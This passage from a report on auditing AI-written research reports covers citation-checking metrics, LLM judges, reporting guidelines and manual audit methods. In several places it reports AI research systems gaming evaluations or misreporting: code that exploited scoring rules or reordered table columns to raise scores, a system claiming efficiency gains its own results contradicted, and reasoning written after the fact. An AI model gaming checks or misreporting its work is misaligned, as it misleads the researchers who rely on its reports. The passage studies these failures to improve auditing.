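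Suppose two models each misjudge ten of 100 records. If they make their mistakes on different records, they agree on 80, and all 80 decisions are correct. If they make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 records and kappa is 1. The models are equally accurate in both cases, but the second pair looks more reliable, and comparing their decisions reveals none of the errors.

Both screeners could plausibly make the same mistakes because they followed the same instructions, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Barbilian and colleagues warn that none of their checks would reveal a blind spot in the instructions.

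The team also tried to measure accuracy as well as agreement. For a sample of 60 records, two AI adjudicators decided the correct entries from the source text, and the team used their shared answers as the reference. The original entries matched this reference 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the item. But records on which the adjudicators disagreed had no reference answer, so the test left out some of the hardest cases. The authors state that this is not a human standard and that nobody checked a sample by hand, which would have taken one person 20 hours for the same 60 records at 20 minutes each.

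The models disagreed on some questions. Two more AI coders checked whether studies had validated their methods on independent material, a central question of the review, and matched the original answers only about half the time.

### RAISE and the joint position statement

The most detailed guidance on using AI in evidence syntheses is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers by methodologists from Cochrane and other organizations. The first version appeared in September 2024 and the third version in March 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *PRISMA-S & AI (Artificial Intelligence)*.

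In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz summarise the guidance for reviewers as four expectations. Reviewers should remain responsible for the work, show that AI does not compromise its rigour, report their use of AI fully, and keep that use under human oversight. They should check that the model version and prompts are recorded, and consider not using a tool whose output they cannot audit.

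Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish validation from verification. Validation means testing whether a tool performs well enough for the review in question, and they expect it when AI screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality. Verification means having a person check the output itself, such as a draft text or a translated search query. The implant review tested its AI screening and extraction only against other AI systems, so it probably falls short of the validation Thomas and Hair intend.

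There is no agreed standard for how well a screening tool must perform. CESAR will drop a tool if it finds fewer than 80% of eligible studies, or if the upper end of the confidence interval for that percentage is below 95%.

RAISE is voluntary, and little of it concerns reporting. *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* counts 87 recommendations in RAISE, of which 15 are about what to report, and 11 of those 15 are for developers.

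Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence syntheses, have turned RAISE into a policy for their authors. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows AI only if authors can show that it will not undermine the synthesis. Authors should declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions on eligibility, data extraction, bias ratings and summaries of the evidence, but they generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar.

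For each tool, authors should report its name, version and date of use, what it did, the evidence that it works, their interests in it, and its limitations. They should publish prompts, outputs, data and code "wherever possible and practical", which leaves them considerable discretion. The statement does not recommend linking each claim to a source passage, so a report could follow it and still be hard to trace.

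### PRISMA and its unofficial extension

Under PRISMA 2020, the standard reporting guideline for systematic reviews, authors should describe any automation tools they used at various stages of the review. PRISMA covers what authors report and doesn't measure how well they did the work. Elicit states in its announcement that PRISMA "expects dual review for every paper", but authors only need to report how many reviewers screened each record and whether they worked independently.

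Two proposed extensions of PRISMA have similar names. PRISMA-AI, which is still in development, is for reviews of research about AI. PRISMA-trAIce is for reviews that use AI as a tool. Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025) proposed PRISMA-trAIce in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* as a checklist for any field of research.

In August 2026, members of the group that oversees PRISMA rejected the second checklist's use of the PRISMA name. In *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) object that the checklist's developers did not follow the approval process or hold a formal consensus exercise, and said little about how they chose the items. They agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI tools and say an official version will appear soon. Until then, authors can still use the checklist, but it has no official standing.

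The names of reporting guidelines can mislead readers. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* says it followed "the AI extension" to PRISMA when reporting its use of AI, but no endorsed extension for that purpose existed as of August 2026. Its authors did not register the review in advance because they expected to keep changing their prompts and methods. Without that registration, an outsider needs every version of the prompts, with dates, to see whether the authors changed them after seeing the results.

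### Medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose recommendations many medical journals follow. In January 2026, it added a section on AI, with separate parts for authors, peer reviewers and editors. According to Journal Metrics, a website about academic publishing, ICMJE bars authors from naming AI as an author and requires them to disclose AI use when they submit a paper.

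The ICMJE recommendations bind authors only if a journal adopts them. In May 2025, ICMJE stopped listing the journals that claim to follow them, so authors have to check each journal's own policy. For example, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Philippine head and neck surgery journal PJOHNS, makes people responsible for accuracy and for attributing quoted material.

| Document | Main requirement for AI use | Binding? |
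|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Validation, human oversight and full reporting | No |
| Joint position statement | Evidence that AI does no harm to the synthesis, and a declaration of AI judgements | For authors who publish with the four organizations, though much of the detail is advice |
| PRISMA 2020 | A description of automation tools | Only if a journal requires it |
| PRISMA-trAIce | A detailed account of AI as a reviewing tool | No, and PRISMA's executive does not endorse it |
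| ICMJE recommendations | Disclosure, and no AI authors | Only if a journal adopts them |
| A journal's own policy | Varies | Yes, for authors who submit to that journal |

These rules mainly apply to authors who submit work for publication. None of them covers someone who asks a research agent a medical question and reads the answer. In that case, the developer chooses what records to store and show.

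### What 229 studies left unreported

Under the joint position statement, authors should justify an AI tool by citing evaluations of its performance, but many evaluations omit details that readers need to judge them. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, published in June 2026, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues surveyed 229 studies up to December 2025, covering 440 separate tests of LLMs on tasks such as screening and data extraction. Christian Cao, who led the development of otto-SR, and David Moher of the PRISMA executive co-wrote the survey.

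They scored how completely the studies reported each item, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.52, but only 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for protocol information. Without the model details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to the version they plan to use. Without a protocol, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried several measures and reported the best one.

In 99.8% of the tests, the studies did not report locking the test set, which means setting aside the test papers until the prompt is final. Suppose researchers try 20 prompts on the same 50 eligible studies, and each prompt would find 90% of eligible studies on average. If the prompts make their errors independently, there is about a 90% chance that the best one will find at least 48 of the 50. The researchers would then report at least 96% for a tool that would average 90% in later reviews. Some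 teams may have locked their test sets without reporting it, but readers cannot tell which ones did.

For 47.5% of the tests, the studies claimed that the model was ready for practical use, and they nearly always qualified the claim. But these qualifications don't supply the missing details, so review authors who cite such a study still need to try the tool on some of their own records.

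## Measuring and checking support by machine

Software can check a report's claims against their sources much faster than a person can, and it produced most of the support rates in SourceCheckup and in the agent tests by Onweller and colleagues. Such rates depend on what the software counts, which text it is given and how strict its criteria for support are.

### Citation recall and precision

Two common measures come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023). *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines them in words that amount to these formulas:

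citation recall = sentences that their cited passages support ÷ all sentences

citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations

Suppose a report has five sentences and eight citations. If the cited passages support four of the sentences, recall is 80%. If six of the citations help support their sentences, precision is 75%. A model can raise recall by attaching more passages to every sentence, but precision falls if the extra passages are irrelevant. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does. In this example, the F1 score would be 77%.

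Attribution to Identified Sources (AIS), a related framework by Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, sets out how to judge whether a named source supports a statement. Its automatic version, AutoAIS, is similar to citation recall. None of these measures assesses whether the source is reliable.

ALCE uses an entailment model, a language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. Its results matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model could not detect partial support, and human raters found that about a third of the citations it labelled irrelevant were relevant.

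### The Auditable Autonomous Research proposal

Recall and precision do not cover conflicting evidence or the time a check takes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a broader standard, Auditable Autonomous Research (AAR). Under AAR, independent reviewers must be able to check an agent's claims using only the report, the cited sources and a provenance graph, without rerunning the work.

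A provenance graph is a network that connects each claim to its sources through the reasoning steps. W3C's PROV format records which files and steps a result came from. The AAR graph also labels each connection as "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and scores the strength of each "supports" connection from 0 to 1. For drug X, the graph could connect two table rows to a subtraction, and the subtraction to the claim of a 5 mmHg reduction. If the report also claimed that every trial found a benefit, a "contradicts" connection could link trial C to that claim.

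The standard has four measures:

provenance coverage = claims with a complete path to their sources ÷ all claims

provenance soundness = citations with a support score above a set threshold ÷ all citations

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts between its sources

audit effort = minutes an expert needs to check a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample

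Suppose a reader can trace eight of a report's 10 claims to their sources. The report's coverage is then 0.80. If nine of its 12 citations support their claims, its soundness is 0.75. If its sources conflict on four points and it mentions only one, its transparency is 0.25. If an expert needs 30 minutes to check five of the claims, the audit effort is six minutes per claim. Coverage and soundness are fairly high in this example even though the report omits three of the four conflicts.

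The scores depend heavily on the judgment of whoever calculates them. Rasheed and colleagues let each field choose its own threshold for soundness, and a stricter threshold gives the same report a lower score. To calculate transparency, someone has to find all the conflicts among the sources that the agent retrieved, so a trial that the search missed does not affect the score.

The paper's worked example also mixes up the measures. It gives a three-claim report a coverage of 0.33 because two of the claims are invented or contradicted, but coverage is supposed to measure whether a claim has a path, not whether it is true. AAR remains a proposal, and the paper reports no scores for real agents.

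Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections, including that larger models will make provenance graphs unnecessary. They reply that readers need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. This is convincing, because readers otherwise cannot tell which claims a retraction affects.

The case of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, is evidence against another objection, that ordinary logs are enough. The system reported making neural network training more efficient, although its own results showed that training took more computation. The logs recorded what the system had run, but independent evaluators still needed hours to work out how it had reached its conclusion. A graph of the reasoning steps would help only if those steps are accurate. A model that writes them after reaching its conclusion could produce a plausible account of reasoning it never used.

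The remaining objections are that graphs cost too much and that checking slows the agent down. Rasheed and colleagues argue that finding errors later costs more. This is plausible, but the savings they cite come from studies that used graphs to help agents solve tasks, not to audit reports.

### Where an automatic check goes wrong

A typical checker splits the report into claims, fetches each cited source, finds the relevant passage and rates whether it supports the claim, and any of these steps can fail.

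Splitting a report into sentences can remove context. Suppose a report reads: "The trial enrolled people aged 40 to 60. Drug X lowered their systolic pressure by 5 mmHg." The second sentence alone doesn't include the age range, so a program that checks it separately could mark it as supported by a trial in a different age group.

Software can also miss claims entirely. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 often put its evidence inside its sentences, so little text was left to check after the software removed the citations. Only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims, compared with 658 of 674 for Claude Opus 5, so the two models' scores cover very different shares of their text.

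A checker may get only the abstract of a cited paper. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested a system that writes about nerve and muscle diseases from a database of facts linked to PubMed papers. GPT-4.1 compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstracts supported 53% of the claims, contradicted 1%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 46%. The paper's summary reports 99% "claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that an abstract did not contradict. The full articles may support many of the 46%, but a check against abstracts alone could not show this.

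A program can pick the wrong passage even when it has the full article. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested this on 1,375 questions about research papers. An ordinary keyword search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, but only 31% for the quarter of answers that shared the fewest words with that passage. Goo and colleagues also warn that truncating the source text makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher.

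Numbers and tables are also difficult for automated checkers. A checker that searches trial A's table for the 5 mmHg reduction will not find it unless it identifies the claim as a difference and does the subtraction.

### Agreement with human experts

The last step is rating support, usually with an entailment model or an LLM judge, which is a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. In the best case, a judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 70 of their cases without seeing the verdicts of the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one person and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the two people. Both people had co-written the paper, and the cases were fairly simple, each with one sentence and a short quotation. Across the full set of cases, two other judges agreed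 less well with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (kappa 0.79 and 0.65).

According to this judge, Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3%. In one case, Opus 5 recommended that a pregnant woman take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation did not include the starting week. When the judge searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from quotations that were too short, so publishing only the 37.1% figure would make the answers look much less reliable than they were.

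Goo and colleagues found much larger differences between the five checkers they tested on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

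The checkers then scored the same set of AI-written answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers largely agreed on which citations had support, but when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. A published rate therefore means little without the name of the checker and its settings.

The results on labelled pairs also don't carry over to real reports. DeBERTa rejected 75% of the supported claims in the test but flagged at most 18% of citations in the AI-written answers. The test claims must have been much harder to match with their passages, perhaps because AI agents stay closer to the wording of their sources. Anyone who uses a checker on biomedical reports needs to test it on a sample of them.

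Judges are weaker when a claim goes slightly beyond its source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 passages. Each passage came with a claim it justified and a slightly stronger one it did not. For example, one passage described a trial in children with prolonged seizures, and the stronger claim was about patients of any age. The judges failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of cases. Asking them explicitly whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording reduced this to 24.5%.

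Ties counted as failures in that test, and a judge that chooses from a few labels will often give both claims the same label. This probably helps explain why counting shared words, which gives finely graded scores, failed less often (32.8%) than the judges did with the ordinary prompt. The improvement with the stricter prompt is still useful because changing the prompt takes a developer almost no effort.

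Models used as judges can also rate a scholarly tone as if it were evidence. Ahmed and colleagues had three older, mostly small models rate how verifiable medical answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary GPT-4.1 answers, which had no usable citations, scored 4.34, and answers with PubMed links scored 4.59. When the researchers gave the models a list showing which PubMed numbers existed and were relevant, the score for ordinary answers fell to 1.38 and the score for answers with links rose to 4.65.

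Three neurologists rated the same kinds of answers without knowing their origin. Their average scores were 2.4 to 3.0 for the ordinary answers and 3.7 to 4.0 for the linked ones. The judges therefore did not detect the difference without the list and overstated it with the list. Their agreement with the doctors also depended on which doctors took part. With the list, the correlation on verifiability was 0.73 in a comparison with two senior neurologists, but 0.25 in a larger comparison with a senior neurologist and a trainee.

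The judges showed no meaningful agreement with the two senior neurologists on whether an answer was safe for a non-specialist to use, and the neurologists did not agree with each other either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes similar results elsewhere, including a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends testing a judge against doctors separately for each criterion, since a judge that can spot missing facts may still be poor at assessing safety.

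Judging each citation accurately also does not guarantee a sound judgment of several papers together. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a paper from the STRIVE trial, which found that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, along with either a later analysis of STRIVE or a paper from a separate trial. The model correctly identified which addition came from an independent trial 10 times out of 10, but when asked to combine the evidence, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

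The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error rate from four in five attempts to none. The study has too few cases to show how common the mistake is, but it supports labelling each extracted value with its trial or cohort.

### Whether judges share the writer's mistakes

A judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had some models grade the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The problem also appeared to extend to different models from the same company. It should be smaller when checking support, since the judge is given the source. But a judge that learned in training that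 drug X prevents strokes might still accept that claim when the cited passage never mentions strokes.

It is less clear whether LLM judges favour their own writing. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek's verdicts with those of judges from two other companies and found no sign that it did. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models showed no preference for their own work when they weren't told who had produced it. However, they scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The models were judging story plans, so the result may not apply to citations, but a developer can easily remove the writer's name before the check.

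LLM judges can also rely too much on the records they receive. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four judges could tell when a newer version had replaced a cited document. With a complete record of replacements, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When some entries were missing, they caught markedly fewer of those replacements than when they had only the documents, usually without comment. Labelling the record as incomplete largely fixed this for three of the judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. A retraction database with gaps could mislead a judge in the same way.

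### What a pass is worth

Even a good checker leaves some errors in a report. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. It flags 16 + 8 = 24 claims and passes 76. Four of the 76 are unsupported, or about 5%. The general formula is

share of passed claims that are unsupported = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the share of claims that are unsupported (here 0.2), d the share of these that the checker catches (0.8), and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags (0.1).

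At 20 minutes per claim, reviewing only the flagged claims would take a person about 8 hours instead of 33. A second checker with the same catch rate would reduce the four remaining errors to about one, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's.

The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to know. Goo and colleagues describe a way to set it in advance. They collect n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, have the checker score them, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, they flag everything that scores no higher than the score in position

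k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. The score of a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the 99 known scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th.

This works only if the new citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues' labelled set consisted of easy cases, in which the passage came from another part of the paper. When they applied the same threshold to harder cases that people had labelled, it caught 37% instead of 90%. In the example of 100 claims, a checker that caught 37% would find about 7 of the 20 unsupported claims. If it still wrongly flagged 8 supported claims, about 15% of the claims it passed would be unsupported. A new threshold based on harder examples restores the catch rate but sends more citations to human reviewers.

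### Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit

A checker that reads only a report and its sources cannot verify the report's calculations. Researchers at Google try to fill this gap with Chain-of-Evidence, a standard that requires every claim to have a recorded path to its evidence. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides the standard into completeness, meaning that every claim has such a path, and correctness, meaning that the evidence on the path supports the claim. The evidence can be a paper, a line in an experiment's log, the code that ran or a table of results.

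The accompanying audit reruns the code to check the number in the paper, looks for code that exploits the scoring system instead of solving the task, searches for each reference in academic databases, and uses LLM judges to compare the methods section with the code. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied it to 75 papers written by five AI systems, including their own system of the same name. The papers were about computer engineering problems, such as scheduling database transactions.

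| System | Scores that rerunning reproduced | Papers with code that broke the rules | References that do not exist | Papers with methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
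| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Readers could not have found some of the errors from the text alone. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, while the submitted code scored 22.79. The system had obtained the higher score with a different version of the code, so a program that traced the number to the system's records would have found a match. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within about 3% of the true one, but its code contained none of the three main components of the new scheduling method it described.

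The comparison favours ScientistOne in some ways. Its developers designed the audit, built the system to meet the same standard, and had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. They acknowledge that AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit and recommend ignoring its results on rule-breaking and methods. The audit also missed a problem in one of ScientistOne's papers, whose code rearranged a table's columns to raise the score. Only one of the five judges flagged this, although the same practice counted as a violation for AI-Researcher. Meng and colleagues disclose the miss and say that they did not estimate how many other failures the audit missed.

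ScientistOne also links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment's log. Software matched 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) to the log, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". The software accepts a difference of up to 5%, which would be too loose for some medical results. For example, p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 differ by about 4% but fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

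The audit checks only that references exist, not that they support the text, and Meng and colleagues have not tested it in biology. In a review of drug X, rerunning the code would show whether the pooled result in the report came from the submitted analysis. An analysis that wrongly treated trial A's participants as a single group would pass the rerun, but comparing it with the methods section might expose the error. If the agent had misread trial C's standard error as a standard deviation, the analysis would pass both checks, because the mistake is in the extracted data.

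## How a researcher audits a report by hand

A person who opens the cited articles can catch mistakes that pass an automatic check, such as a standard error recorded as a standard deviation. Manual checks are slow, so a researcher has to choose which claims to check. It makes sense to start with the claims that matter most and to do the quick checks before the slow ones.

### Listing the claims

Suppose an AI-written report concludes that "drug X lowers systolic blood pressure by 4.3 mmHg in adults of all ages". The report, its sources and its errors are invented. It makes ten claims:

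| No. | Claim | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In trial A, drug X lowered systolic pressure by 5 mmHg more than placebo | Trial A |
| 2 | In trial B, the difference was 3 mmHg | Trial B |
| 3 | The pooled reduction is 4.3 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 5.5) | Analysis code |
| 4 | Nobody has published another placebo-controlled trial of drug X | None |
| 5 | Drug X also works in people over 80 | A review article |
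| 6 | High blood pressure is a leading cause of stroke | A guideline |
| 7 | Patients take drug X once a day | Trial A |
| 8 | Headaches were more common with drug X than with placebo | Trial A |
| 9 | People who take drug X have fewer falls | A cohort study |
| 10 | Two-thirds of the patients in trial B took other blood pressure drugs | Trial B |

For each claim, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would have to change if the claim were false. It would for claims 1 to 5. Many reports would not state claim 4, but a pooled result always depends on having found the relevant trials, so the auditor should add that claim if it is missing.

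Peer reviewers make a similar choice, though less systematically. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers of computing research and surveyed another 203 for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*. The interviewees mostly checked citations behind a paper's central arguments and skipped those for background claims, especially claims that sounded reasonable. One thought only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might really matter. The interviewees attributed their limited checking to a lack of time, unfamiliar topics and missing guidance. The researchers also examined the reviewer guidelines of six conferences, and none explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

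It is better to choose which claims to check by asking which ones the conclusion depends on. Skipping claims that sound reasonable is risky, because a model's errors usually sound reasonable too.

### From the source to the verdict

Next, the auditor confirms that each source exists and matches its reference, and looks it up in a retraction database. This takes a minute or two per source. In the example, every link works, but the journal has retracted the cohort study cited for claim 9.

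Then the auditor reads the cited passage and enough of the surrounding article to know who took part, what the researchers compared and how long the study lasted. A 1980 letter about opioids shows why this matters. It reported that addiction was rare in hospital patients with no history of it, and later papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fang and colleagues describe a 2017 analysis which found that fewer than 20% of these citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

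For drug X, claims 1 and 2 match the tables in the two articles, and the trials have different registration numbers, so they are separate studies. Claim 8 reverses the result of trial A, in which headaches were less common with the drug. Claim 5 takes longer to check because the auditor has to look up the trial that the review article cites for it, and can't find that trial in any database.

The fourth step is to recompute the numbers that the conclusion depends on. The inputs should come from the articles' tables, because rerunning the report's code would only repeat any mistake in it. Pooling trials A and B with the same weights as before confirms the reduction of 4.3 mmHg, but the confidence interval should be 2.1 to 6.6, not the reported 3.2 to 5.5. The agent had treated each trial's participants as a single group, which halves the standard errors. Some analyses also need a new test,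 such as the comparison with random genes in the outside audit of Kosmos.

The checks so far would not reveal a missing study, so the auditor also runs an independent search. They can look in trial registries, papers that cite trials A and B, and databases searched under the drug's other names. If the report's search log and list of excluded studies are available, the auditor can also see at which step a study was missed or dropped. In the example, a search for the drug's development code finds trial C, which lowers the pooled reduction to 3.7 mmHg. The auditor can miss studies too, so they should note which databases they searched and when.

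Last, the auditor records a verdict for each claim, with the reason and the location of the evidence:

| No. | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | Results table: −13 − (−8) = −5 |
| 2 | Supported | Results table |
| 3 | Partly supported | The estimate is right but the interval is too narrow |
| 4 | Contradicted | Trial C exists |
| 5 | Not supported | The review relies on a trial that nobody can find |
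| 6 | Supported | Guideline, introduction |
| 7 | Supported | Methods section |
| 8 | Contradicted | Headaches were less common with drug X |
| 9 | Not supported | The journal retracted the study |
| 10 | Could not check | The figure is in an appendix that the auditor could not open |

Claims that the researcher could not check need their own label, because counting them as correct would make the report look better than it is. Which claims failed matters more than how many. Correcting claim 8 takes one word and does not change the conclusion, but without claim 5 the report has no evidence about people over 80. A better conclusion would be that drug X lowers systolic pressure by about 3.7 mmHg in the age groups that the trials studied.

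### How much a sample can show

An auditor can check every claim in a short report that makes ten. Checking 200 claims at 20 minutes each would take 67 hours, so for a report that long most auditors would check a sample. They should use a random number generator to select the sample, since people tend to pick claims that look suspicious or easy.

Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance of finding none is about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives roughly the same limit. If the whole report has just 200 claims, the limit is closer to 4%, because the auditor has checked 30% of them. If the auditor had found three errors in the 60, the best estimate would be 5%, but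 the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%.

Small samples can easily miss every error. If 10 of 200 claims are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them is

190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 = 0.34

Larger samples do better, but they are still likely to miss any one particular claim:

| Claims checked (of 200) | Chance of missing all 10 errors | Chance of missing one particular claim | Time at 20 minutes each |
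|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 90% | 7 hours |
| 50 | 5% | 75% | 17 hours |
| 60 | 3% | 70% | 20 hours |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 67 hours |

This is why the auditor should check every claim that the conclusion depends on and sample only the rest. If one of 12 such claims is wrong, a random sample of 20 from all 200 claims will miss that error 90% of the time, while checking all 12 takes four hours. In 20 hours, the auditor could check those 12 and a random 48 of the other 188. If the 48 contain no errors, the error rate among the other claims could still be about 6%, but those errors should not change the conclusion.

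*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) instead recommends checking every reference that a general-purpose chatbot generates, but only a 25% sample of the data that tools such as Elicit extract directly from papers. The sample should be stratified, meaning that it includes items of each type. A 25% sample is enough to judge whether a tool is generally reliable, but not enough for the numbers in a meta-analysis, where one misread value can change the conclusion, as trial C's standard error did.

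An automatic checker can flag doubtful claims for the auditor to read first. The random sample should still include claims that the checker passed, so that the auditor can estimate how many errors it misses.

### Whether readers open the citations

Most readers do very little of this checking. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied 2025 logs from ScholarQA, an Allen Institute for AI tool that writes literature reports with citations for researchers. Users clicked through to a paper from about 4% to 6% of reports. Some also checked without clicking through, by opening excerpts from cited papers inside the report. Users opened these excerpts 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first, so they may learn to check with experience.

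People seldom check references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. The students were highly satisfied with most of the chatbots, including some with poor references.

Several experiments have tested whether citations make people trust an answer regardless of what the sources contain. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated its answers. Some saw real search results as citations, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than real ones did. People trusted answers with five citations no more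 than answers with one.

Participants hovered over a citation, which revealed its web address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). When the links were random, participants who hovered trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73 out of 10). Seeing the address was apparently enough to cancel the citations' effect on trust, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to look.

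In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 US adults. Adding references raised trust about as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. However, the increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, and neither healthcare nor vaccination was among them, so the effect may be weaker for medical questions.

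Whether more citations earn more trust is less clear. In *Search Arena* (2025), users choosing between answers from models with web search tended to prefer the one with more citations. Irrelevant citations were associated with preference almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). This seems to conflict with the finding that five citations earned no more trust than one, but users can prefer an answer without trusting it more. They may simply like having more to read.

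In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once. Some of them checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again, which does little to verify it.

### The PaperTrail experiment

Clearer links between an AI's answer and its sources might encourage readers to check more. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an interface that breaks both the answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches the two sets.

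The screen has three panels. The user edits a draft in the left panel and asks a language model questions about a set of papers in the middle one. The right panel lists the papers' claims relevant to the question, with the supporting sentences. Claims included in the answer appear in teal, and omitted claims, which ordinary citations cannot show, appear in red. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

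Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does the splitting and most of the matching, makes mistakes. It recovered 62% of the reference claims on one test set and 88% on another. The display also covers only the papers in the system, so it could not have shown trial C if the search had missed it.

The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, most of whom used language models at least once a week. Each completed two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that linked sentences in the answer to exact passages in the papers. They worked with four papers about missions to Mars. In one task they edited an AI-written comparison of the papers, and in the other an AI-written defence of one paper against likely criticism. Each draft was about 300 words long, and the suggested time was 20 minutes per task.

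The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the model, and measured their reliance on it by how little of the draft they changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
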